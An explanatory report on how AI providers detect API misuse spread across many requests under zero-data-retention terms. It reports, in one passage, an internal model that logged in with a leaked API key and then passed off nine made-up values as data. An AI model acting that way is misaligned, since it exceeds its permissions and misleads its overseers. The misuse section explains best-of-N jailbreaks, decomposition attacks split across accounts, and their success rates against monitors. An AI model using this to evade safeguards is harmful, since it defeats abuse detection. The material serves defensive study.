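# Detecting AI API misuse across many requests without keeping customer data

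## How AI companies check API traffic for misuse

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another over a network. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their AI models through APIs. A business writes software that sends text to the model and receives text back, and the people who use that software may never see the AI company's name. Each exchange, called a request, consists of a prompt sent to the model and the response it returns.

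The companies that run the models, called providers, forbid uses such as fraud and cyberattacks. To enforce these rules, they run automated checks on API traffic and commonly keep a record of it for some weeks. Many business customers object to this record. Banks and hospitals, for example, send material they have promised to protect. Some customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions.

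### The path of one request

Suppose a software company sells a contract-review tool to law firms. A lawyer pastes a contract into the tool and asks which clauses are unusual. The software company is the customer organisation, which accepted the provider's terms and pays the bill. Its developers wrote the code that calls the model. The lawyer is an end user, who may have no agreement with the provider. The contract concerns the lawyer's own client, who probably knows nothing about the tool or the provider. The request goes through the following steps, in simplified order.

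1. The lawyer's text reaches the software company's server. The company can check it here, before any AI provider receives it, and OpenAI, in *Safety best practices*, offers developers a free moderation service for the purpose. The company may also store the text under its own policies. A provider's promises do not cover that copy.

2. The server sends the request to the provider. With the text goes an API key, a secret string that works like a password and shows which account is calling. (It has nothing to do with the encryption keys that come up below.) The developer can add a code for the end user, such as "user_123456" in the sample code of OpenAI's *Safety checks*, so that the provider can tell one lawyer from another without needing a name. TLS, the protocol that also secures ordinary web pages, encrypts the text on the way.

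3. The provider checks the account. It can refuse a request at this point without examining a word of the contract. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for example, a request for the model Claude Fable 5 returns an error if the organisation's retention settings do not meet that model's requirements.

4. Automated systems examine the content. OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material on submission, and since GPT-5 it has also run safety classifiers meant to stop people from getting at hazardous information. A provider can run checks of this kind on the prompt, on the response or on both.

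5. The model reads the prompt and writes a response. The provider may store something here purely for speed. When many requests begin with the same long text, the system can save the intermediate numbers that the model computed from it and use them again, a technique called prompt caching. OpenAI may hold these numbers, in encrypted form, on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them promptly after they expire. If the model calls an outside tool on a third party's server, some of the text goes there too, and that party's retention policy applies to it.

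6. The response travels back through the software company's server to the lawyer. The provider, for its part, may now hold usage figures for billing, an entry in a log that it uses to look for abuse, and whatever data the feature in question needs.

Some customers reach the model through a cloud company instead of its developer, which changes who handles the data. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from several developers, Amazon rather than Anthropic is the data processor for requests to Claude, and customers have to consult Amazon's retention terms. One customer can also have several retention settings at once, because OpenAI lets an approved organisation choose its retention controls for each project and Anthropic allows different settings for different workspaces.

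### Content, derived data and account metadata

A promise about one kind of record does not cover the other kinds. Content is the text, images and files in prompts and responses, such as a contract and the model's comments on it. Derived data is anything that software computes from content, such as a classifier's score, a summary, a category label or an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that places a text close to others of similar meaning. Account metadata, such as who pays and how many requests came in on a given day, describes the account and its activity without drawing on content.

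Derived data varies widely in how much it reveals. A score of 0.02 for "cyberattack" reveals almost nothing about the contract, while a good summary might reveal most of it. This matters because Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, even when those results are computed from inputs and outputs covered by ZDR.

The providers' own terms do not match these distinctions exactly. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as "metadata derived from that customer content", but defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that do not contain customer content. This leaves it unclear whether a classifier score counts as "containing" the text it was derived from. OpenAI's list of system data includes billing information and usage statistics, but also the structured output schema, a template that developers use to force the model's answer into fixed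 fields. A developer who names a field after a patient or a secret project has put content into the schema. Anthropic caches such schemas separately from messages, without the protections it gives to health information in prompts and responses, and instructs customers to keep patient details out of the schemas.

### What a classifier does

A classifier is an automated system that labels or scores a request, or a set of requests, for signs of misuse. Some are small models trained on labelled examples, and others are general language models that apply a written rule. UC San Diego's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the university, gives a simple example of the second kind. Before a request goes to the main model, a short program sends it to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model for this job, with a policy that prohibits requests for credentials or secret keys. The safeguard model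 returns a verdict in a fixed format, and the developer's code can stop the request or let it through.

Many classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. The system might block the response, or it might only flag the log entry for another system or a person to review.

Wherever the threshold is set, the classifier will miss some harmful requests that score below it (missed detections, or false negatives) and flag some harmless requests that score above it (false alarms, or false positives). False alarms are especially hard to avoid in computer security, because an engineer testing their own employer's network may write much the same prompt as an intruder.

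Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more misuse. Because misuse is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 100 requests in a million are harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to real misuse. At a higher threshold, it might wrongly flag only 0.01% of harmless requests, or about 100, and catch 70 harmful ones. About 40% of flags would then be correct, which makes them worth reviewing, but the classifier would miss 25 more harmful requests.

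Automated review of flagged traffic is improving, but a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The reviewer needs the flagged text to do this. If it has been deleted and only a score of 0.97 remains, the reviewer can't check whether the flag was correct.

### Abuse monitoring logs and application state

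Providers keep that text in an abuse monitoring log, a record of API use that helps them enforce their rules. OpenAI writes such logs by default and keeps them for up to 30 days. An entry may contain the prompt, the response and the classifier outputs. OpenAI may keep entries longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Thirty days is OpenAI's ordinary retention period, but a court can in principle lengthen it. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other plaintiffs asked the court to make the company retain all user content indefinitely. OpenAI fought the demand and told API customers that it affected them unless they had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

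Anthropic's default is less clear. The company says in its API documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, except with its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models and for which it requires 30-day retention. Yet the setting that turns on 30-day retention is called "Standard data retention". In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic also tells organisations without ZDR that the Covered Model rule changes nothing for them, which suggests that it was already keeping their data. A customer who needs certainty should probably check its contract.

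Application state is data that the provider stores separately so that a feature can work. If a developer uploads a file on Monday for the model to consult on Thursday, the provider has to keep the file until then. OpenAI sets both retention periods for each endpoint (the address of one function of the API), and the two often differ.

| OpenAI endpoint | Abuse monitoring log | Application state |
|---|---|---|
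| Chat completions (an exchange of messages with a model) | 30 days | None, with exceptions |
| Files | 30 days | Until deleted or expired |
| Agents | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Audio transcriptions | None | None |
| Moderations | None | None |

For chat completions, the exceptions are that OpenAI keeps audio output for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue, and the numbers from prompt caching for up to a day. The Responses endpoint, which does a similar job, by default stores response data for at least 30 days as application state, in addition to the abuse monitoring log. Anthropic's batch service, which accepts many requests at once and returns the results later, keeps data for 29 days because it cannot work without storage.

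When a developer deletes an uploaded file, the log entry for a request that used the file can remain until its 30-day retention period ends. Similarly, a customer may persuade a provider to leave content out of its abuse monitoring logs but still have plenty of content on the provider's servers after using a feature that depends on storage.

Providers encrypt such records at rest, meaning while they are stored on a disk. This scrambles the data, and a long secret number called a key turns it back into readable text. OpenAI uses a common standard called AES-256 and lets customers supply their own keys for stored content. Encryption at rest protects the records if someone steals the disk, but anyone who can use the key can still read them.

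### The conflict, and the events of 2026

A check that examines one request, acts on it and then discards it is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's existing safety systems for ZDR customers work this way, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same of Anthropic's older systems. Such checks cannot detect misuse that no single request reveals. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might ask either question. Together they may be preparation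 for a break-in, but a system can connect them only if it still has something from the first conversation when the second arrives, and the provider has promised ZDR customers not to keep the content of either. Retaining that content would let the system connect them, but many of the businesses that Anthropic consulted, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with retention, even though they accepted the security argument for it.

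Both companies changed their arrangements in the second half of 2026, after Anthropic had moved first in June:

- 9 June: Anthropic's rule of 30-day retention for Covered Models takes effect.
- 19 August: OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing (PSP), its system for automated review across related requests.
- 1 September: Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system for automated review of records in the customer's own cloud storage.
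- 22 September: OpenAI starts to roll out PSP in phases, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy.
- Late November: Anthropic opens EFS as a public beta, which Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November.

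## What zero data retention promises

In a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider promises not to keep prompts and responses after processing them. This promise is narrower than the name suggests. It covers content, so account metadata falls outside it and derived data may too. It applies only to the provider's copy, and the customer can still store every word. It also takes effect only after processing. Until then, the provider's machines have to hold the text in readable form so the model can process it.

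### Four promises under one name

When OpenAI described ZDR in August 2026, it said that it does not retain prompts or responses after processing, that its staff cannot review customer content, and that it does not train models on enterprise data unless the customer opts in. A buyer may well also assume that nobody else can obtain the content. Any of these four conditions can hold while another fails.

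A provider that promises not to train on customer content may still store it. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since 1 March 2023, but by default it still logs that data for up to 30 days.

A provider can also store content that its staff never read, as OpenAI does under one of the arrangements in the table below. Software may still examine that content. Convective points out that a promise about "personnel" covers people, not automated systems. Conversely, an engineer who watched live traffic to trace a fault could read prompts that the company never stored.

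Outsiders can read content that nobody has stored. NEAR AI disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had broken into one of the servers that run AI models for its customers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations from its Private Chat product, but the intruder did take chat histories from 18 agents on an older system.

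Storage still adds to the risk. Together AI, another company that hosts models, collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and kept them in a private repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then accidentally published a credential for that repository, and an outsider used it to download the samples. If Together AI had deleted the samples after the tests, the credential would have exposed much less.

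### OpenAI's six arrangements

OpenAI currently treats API customers' content in one of six ways. (PSP is Private Safety Processing.)

| Arrangement | What happens to content |
|---|---|
| Default logging | OpenAI may keep it in the abuse monitoring log for up to 30 days. |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI leaves it out of the log, but API features can still store it. |
| ZDR | OpenAI leaves it out of the log and also turns off the optional storage of responses. |
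| ZDR with PSP | As for ZDR, but automated systems also review related requests, using storage that the customer controls. |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI keeps it in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and bars human review unless the law requires it. |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it. |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR both keep content out of the abuse monitoring log, but they differ in how they handle application state. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the Responses endpoint still stores response data unless the developer sets the "store" parameter to false. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats "store" as false even when a request sets it to true.

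OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers after notifying them in writing, and either Private Retention or Safety Retention then applies. Safety Retention must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but OpenAI states no such condition for Private Retention. A customer with ZDR today therefore has no guarantee of having it for the next model.

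An "eligible" customer is one that OpenAI has approved for zero data retention. The customer must apply through the sales team, accept additional requirements, and take responsibility for making its users follow OpenAI's policies. Even after approval, an administrator can turn zero data retention off for a project by selecting "None". Customers who want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States also need approval for one of its data retention controls, so some apply as much for the storage location as for privacy.

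An endpoint is eligible if OpenAI stores no content from it as application state under ZDR, apart from listed limitations. Of the 28 endpoints in OpenAI's current list, 13 are eligible, including the main ones for exchanging messages with a model. The other 15 include those for files, batches, fine-tuning, agents and stored conversations.

### What OpenAI can still hold under ZDR

The clearest exception is for child sexual abuse material. If a classifier detects possible abuse material in a submitted image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even for customers with ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or Private Retention.

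This stems from a reporting duty in section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, and must preserve what it reported for a year. The statute does not require providers to search for such material, so OpenAI chooses to scan, but once a reviewer has confirmed that an image appears to show abuse, OpenAI cannot simply delete it.

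OpenAI stores a flagged image, a person looks at it, and an outside body may receive it. The classifier will sometimes be wrong, so if a children's hospital sends clinical photographs to a model, a reviewer at OpenAI could see one of them, even with ZDR.

The other exceptions are more mundane, and most exist because a feature would not work without them.

Prompt caching can retain data for up to a day after processing, and OpenAI lists this among the limitations on ZDR-eligible endpoints. Developers have limited control over it. With GPT-5.5, requesting in-memory-only caching returns an error. With GPT-5.6 and later models, developers can set a minimum lifetime for the cache, but this does not change the maximum retention period.

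A developer can ask the model to work on a long task in the background and check later whether it has finished. OpenAI also keeps the response to such a task on disk for roughly 10 minutes so that the developer can retrieve it.

Developers are probably more likely to be misled by ineligible endpoints, because these still store application state when ZDR is on. Files that developers upload stay on OpenAI's servers even in a ZDR project. Objects made with the older Assistants endpoints stay there until 30 days after the developer deletes them, or indefinitely if the developer never does.

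Outside tools follow the retention policies of whoever runs them. OpenAI's terms for US health data reflect this by excluding web search with live internet access and covering an offline mode only when the request comes from a ZDR project within a ZDR organisation.

OpenAI promises to exclude "customer content" from the abuse monitoring log, but it counts classifier outputs as metadata. On that wording, a log entry under ZDR could keep the account, the time and a risk score, but not the text. OpenAI has said that its safety systems already send it a signal about the type of activity when they identify a risk.

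### How Anthropic's terms differ

Anthropic offers ZDR to some business customers, subject to its approval. It promises not to keep their prompts and responses, except as needed to comply with the law or "combat misuse or harm". Complying with the law could mean obeying a court order to preserve data. The misuse exception differs more from OpenAI's terms, because it lets Anthropic keep flagged prompts and responses if it needs them to deal with the misuse. Anthropic sets no time limit where it states this exception.

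OpenAI's standing exception covers flagged images. Before OpenAI could retain a ZDR customer's flagged text, it would have to notify the customer in writing and move them to another arrangement for that model. Anthropic's customers have agreed in advance that it may retain flagged text. This makes Anthropic's written promise weaker, though a ZDR customer whose requests never look like misuse may notice no difference.

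On derived data, Anthropic's terms are more explicit than OpenAI's, since they state outright that classifier results are an exception to ZDR.

Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) agreements also cover less than a buyer might expect. They apply to eligible APIs, products used with a business customer's API key, and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) on Enterprise plans, but not to consumer plans. Anthropic approves each organisation separately, so a company with three organisations on the platform has to make sure all three have ZDR. The 30-day rule for Covered Models also overrides ZDR, unless the customer uses its own storage under the newer arrangement.

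### Does a score, an embedding or a pointer count?

A provider that deletes a prompt but keeps its risk score, say 0.97, has arguably retained nothing that ZDR covers. Nobody can reconstruct the prompt from one number, and if providers could keep no scores, they could not count how often a customer's requests had set off a classifier.

However, the score is a lasting record of something the customer wrote. A dated score of 0.97 for "biological weapons" on a law firm's account indicates something about the firm's work that day. The provider can also act on the score after the text that might have cleared the customer is gone. The narrower reading fits both companies' terms better, but a firm that has promised a client that it will leave no trace with third parties should not rely on that reading.

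An embedding is harder to leave out of the promise than a score because it holds far more information about the text. A person would learn nothing from looking at its numbers, but software can sometimes reconstruct part of the text from them. Even without reconstruction, a provider could compare the embedding with that of a known document and find out whether the customer had sent something similar.

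"Zero retention" is a misleading description if the provider can recover much of the content from what it stores, whatever the format. A defender of embeddings might reply that reconstruction takes deliberate effort, that the provider can commit not to attempt it, and that a detector can't connect requests without some record of their meaning. These are reasons to allow embeddings under strict controls, but the provider would still be keeping customer data.

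ZDR with PSP is a third case. As Convective describes the system, it encrypts a prompt and response if a classifier refers the request for further review or a sampling rule selects it, then writes them to the customer's own cloud storage with a 30-day expiry. The customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the customer has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its own key alone.

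OpenAI can fairly say that it does not retain the content. The reference contains no text, and a thief who stole the index would still need access to the customer's storage and a way to decrypt its contents. But OpenAI requires the record so that its own systems can use it, and OpenAI chose how long it is kept. The customer now holds up to a month of selected AI conversations that it might otherwise never have kept. Its security and deletion policies have to cover them, and an opponent in a lawsuit might ask for them.

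Whether this should count as ZDR depends on why the customer wanted it. A bank that worried about the provider's staff or a break-in at the provider gets most of what it asked for, but a law firm that told a client no transcript would exist anywhere does not.

### The Dragos canary study

Customers cannot inspect a provider's disks, so they mostly take ZDR on trust. In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published an attempt to test such promises from outside, led by its chief research officer, HD Moore. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported break-ins at three AI providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored ZDR settings.

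From July to November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as web links and keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and logged every attempt to use a key. Security researchers call such bait a canary. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the team could trace each use of a secret to the prompt that contained it, and to the model and privacy setting used.

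The team also mapped about 2,000 routes that requests took. Many customers reach models through a router, a company that accepts requests through one API and passes them to the companies that run the models. Several hundred of the routes included a system the team could not identify.

The three breached companies were hosting providers, and none knew of the intrusion until Dragos told them. The earliest breach went back to mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. Constantin (2026) adds in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the three companies were also processing real customers' requests at the time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

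In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag, but that alone does not show that the providers broke their promise not to store them. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived, though KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, no deletion rule could have protected those requests, because the attackers copied them before the provider had stored anything.

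Other leaks required no break-in. On an open marketplace where the cheapest seller wins each request, some sellers turned on logging and read the traffic they handled. Dragos also found a router that sent part of its traffic to this marketplace without disclosing it. A ZDR flag binds the company that receives it, but the customer may not know which companies handle the request after that.

The best evidence of broken retention promises concerns a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name. Dragos found that the laboratory's systems had visited the planted links in over half of the prompts meant for its models, and in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR. In one case, someone posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first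 eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has since published its own explanation. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, MiniMax's security monitoring extracted web addresses from some requests that other companies forwarded to it, including ZDR requests. The system stored the addresses in security logs and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax has deleted the recorded addresses and turned the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed. A web address copied from a prompt is content, so the security system kept part of those prompts word for word, and a private link may be the most sensitive part of a prompt.

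OpenRouter, a large router, acted on the findings within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three breached ones.

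Three hosts have publicly disclosed incidents. Stored test samples leaked from Together AI, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an attacker at the hosting company Phala took over a server that lacked its full security protections and could read requests during processing. At Novita, a routing error sent some requests to MiniMax, which customers had not expected. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts, which addresses the kind of leak it had but would not have helped Phala's customers.

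The study has limited bearing on OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises. The confirmed thefts happened at companies that host models, the logging happened among resellers, and nothing in the findings shows that either lab broke its ZDR terms. Dragos considers buying directly from a first-tier provider the least exposed option. But when a customer reaches OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a router, the router and any other company along the way can see the whole prompt.

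Dragos did, however, record large US providers returning to links from its prompts. Cornelißen reports that one did so more than two months after a single request to its search endpoint, so someone had evidently kept the address. But a search service may store web addresses as part of its ordinary work, and nothing indicates that the request carried a ZDR flag. This looks more like the gap in ZDR coverage for tools and ineligible endpoints than a broken promise.

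Canaries also work only if someone follows the link or tries the key. If a provider had stored every prompt for a year but never done either, Dragos could not have distinguished it from one that stored nothing.

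## Misuse that shows only across many requests

Cross-request misuse is misuse that a human or automated reviewer can recognise only from several requests taken together. Other misuse is recognisable from a single request, as when a person asks outright for ransomware.

Models do not retain earlier calls, so software often resends the whole conversation with each new message. Checking the latest request then covers the earlier messages too. Misuse that shows only across many requests therefore mostly involves separate conversations, separate accounts, or work too long to resend in full.

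### Five kinds

| Kind of misuse | What one request shows | What the whole series shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts to get past a safeguard | An odd prompt, blocked or allowed | Hundreds of near-copies of a prompt that the provider keeps blocking |
| A harmful task divided into harmless-looking parts | An ordinary question | Answers that add up to something the provider would refuse |
| Activity spread over several accounts | A light user with a plausible job | Several accounts working towards one goal |
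| Use of stolen credentials | A valid key from a paying customer | Work unlike anything that customer did before |
| An AI agent that exceeds what its user authorised | A routine step, such as a search or a deletion | A step that the user ruled out or never allowed |

The kinds overlap, and a determined attacker may combine several.

Anthropic's example of repeated attempts is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each blocked prompt, viewed alone, looks like a success for the provider, so the provider has to count blocked prompts to notice the attack.

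Researchers call splitting a harmful task into requests that look innocent a decomposition attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite fraudsters who used AI models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. Honest applicants ask for cover letters and help with interview questions every day, so each of these requests looks innocent on its own.

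Dividing a task into separate requests hides its purpose. Spreading those requests over several accounts also hides that one person is behind them, so even the complete history of one account may look harmless. Detecting this kind of misuse depends on how well the provider can link the accounts.

When someone misuses a customer's stolen credentials, the customer is a victim. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an attacker who used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with the owners' traffic. A classifier might still catch a blatantly harmful request sent with a stolen key, but the provider would then suspect the customer instead of the attacker.

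An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker being involved. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that, when asked for county earnings data, searched for leaked API keys and logged in with one. It still failed to get the data, and then presented nine values as if it had copied them from a chart. In another case, an Anthropic employee's agent started sub-agents, one of which deleted other jobs, probably by accident. Whether a deletion is acceptable depends on what the user asked for. A single-request check can compare the two only if the request still contains the user's instructions, which it won't if the sub-agent received only a narrow instruction of its own.

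### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that a safeguard stops 999 harmful attempts in every 1,000, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If a safeguard lets through one attempt in 1,000, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A safeguard that lets through one in 10,000 cuts the chance of success in 1,000 attempts from 63% to about 10%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by making 10,000 attempts, which software can send cheaply.

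Counting blocked attempts reduces the attacker's chance of success far more. If the provider closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the attacker has about a 2% chance of success on that account. But an attacker with 50 accounts that the provider cannot link has 1,000 attempts again.

Real attempts are not independent, because variations of one prompt resemble each other. A classifier that blocks one will probably block most of the rest, so the true chance may be well below 63%. But attackers can also learn from each refusal. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated attacker who never changed approach with one who adapted based only on whether the provider had blocked each earlier attempt. The adaptive attacker succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the other.

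The formula also extends to tasks divided into several parts. If each attempt at part *i* succeeds with probability *r_i*, then with *R* attempts per part, the attacker's chance of getting every part is the product of the terms 1 − (1 − *r_i*)^*R*. For example, if a task has four parts and a safeguard blocks half of all attempts, an attacker who tries each part once gets all four about 6% of the time. With five attempts per part, this rises to 88%.

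### Three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, which claimed that the work was authorised security testing.

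Anthropic does not explain how it discovered this campaign. Discovery probably did not require records linking requests, because the criminal had Claude write ransom notes that listed the stolen data, and one such request should be enough for a classifier to detect. The earlier network scanning was more ambiguous, so a system that connected requests might have detected the campaign sooner. Counting the victims certainly meant comparing many sessions. Anthropic then began to build a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method, which suggests that its existing checks had missed at least part of it. It does not disclose how long the criminal had been active, or whether any request had already been flagged.

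The espionage case is better evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation against roughly 30 targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and its operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

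According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. To recognize sustained activity, Anthropic's systems must have kept some information from one request to the next, though not necessarily the content. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, and a count of requests per account would have shown this without storing any text. Anthropic does not specify whether the volume or the content led to detection. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them, which would have been hard to do without stored prompts.

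Outsiders cannot check much of this. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these traces, defenders cannot tell whether the same group attacked them too.

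The September 2026 threat report also describes a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Two members were undergraduates. The group took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It ran separate streams of work for intrusions, reconnaissance of foreign governments, malware, and a search for unknown flaws in security products.

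Recognising that these streams belonged to one programme required comparing many sessions. A single session might still have revealed a good deal, because the group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions and used them to resume work in later sessions. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention, how many accounts the group used or how long it operated before the bans.

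Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it describes those in its 2026 report as notable and novel, not typical. It also cites espionage and extortion campaigns as reasons for keeping customers' data, so it has an incentive to publish cases in which such records mattered. But the retention rule it was arguing for could also cost it money. Axios quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success".

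The larger difficulty is the lack of rates. Anthropic does not report how many campaigns its single-request checks stopped, and nobody can count the campaigns that went unnoticed. The cyber operations in the 2026 report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable models for which it requires retention. Some leads also came from outside Anthropic, although stored requests may have helped to confirm them. A tip from outside investigators led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and public reporting led it to accounts that North Korean workers were using to hold remote jobs under false pretences.

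### How often single-request checks fail

In a controlled test, researchers know which requests belong to an attack, so they can count how many go undetected. For their 2025 benchmark, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. They kept a question only if weak models usually got it wrong, safety-trained models refused it, and several strong models that did not refuse agreed on the answer. A weak model without safeguards then divided each question into innocuous parts, put them to a strong model and combined the answers.

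The team tried two ways of dividing the biology questions. The table shows the share answered correctly using the way that worked better for most models.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Division helped most with the models that refused most and added little with o3-mini, which mostly answered the questions anyway. The GPT-5 row somewhat overstates the benefit, because the questions were multiple-choice and a model that refuses scores worse than one that guesses. An attacker's real gain is the improvement over what the weak model scored alone, which was close to chance.

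The team then tested whether Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, could distinguish parts of harmful questions from similar parts of questions that models answer freely. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on divided questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks, and training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Judging a user's most suspicious prompts together helped a larger model more, raising its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, though an attacker could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless requests.

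*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hard exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone, but solved 37 to 40% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents without giving them the overall goal. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack when all the parts of a task appeared in one conversation, but only about 20% when the parts were in separate conversations under different accounts.

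The 20% figure for single-conversation checks varies with the test conditions. In a later test with simulated traffic, the team counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, a single-conversation monitor caught 75% of campaigns and wrongly interrupted 2.7% of harmless conversations. A monitor that also compared accounts caught 81 to 87% at similar false alarm rates. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and 1.47% of the harmless ones interrupted, the single-conversation monitor caught 55% of campaigns and the monitor that compared accounts caught 66%.

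Even a 1.47% false-positive rate would interrupt about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, so a provider with millions of users would probably want a much lower rate, even though it would then miss more attacks. Comparing accounts improved detection modestly in all of these tests.

Two further studies reach different conclusions about how far memory can help. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that recognises more than 76% of divided tasks, with a false alarm rate below 0.2%, without knowing which user sent which request. The later study of unlinkable identities, which has the same lead author, set a harder test. It used 91 programming tasks that models refuse, made up of 365 parts, and 11,393 harmless requests for those same parts. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

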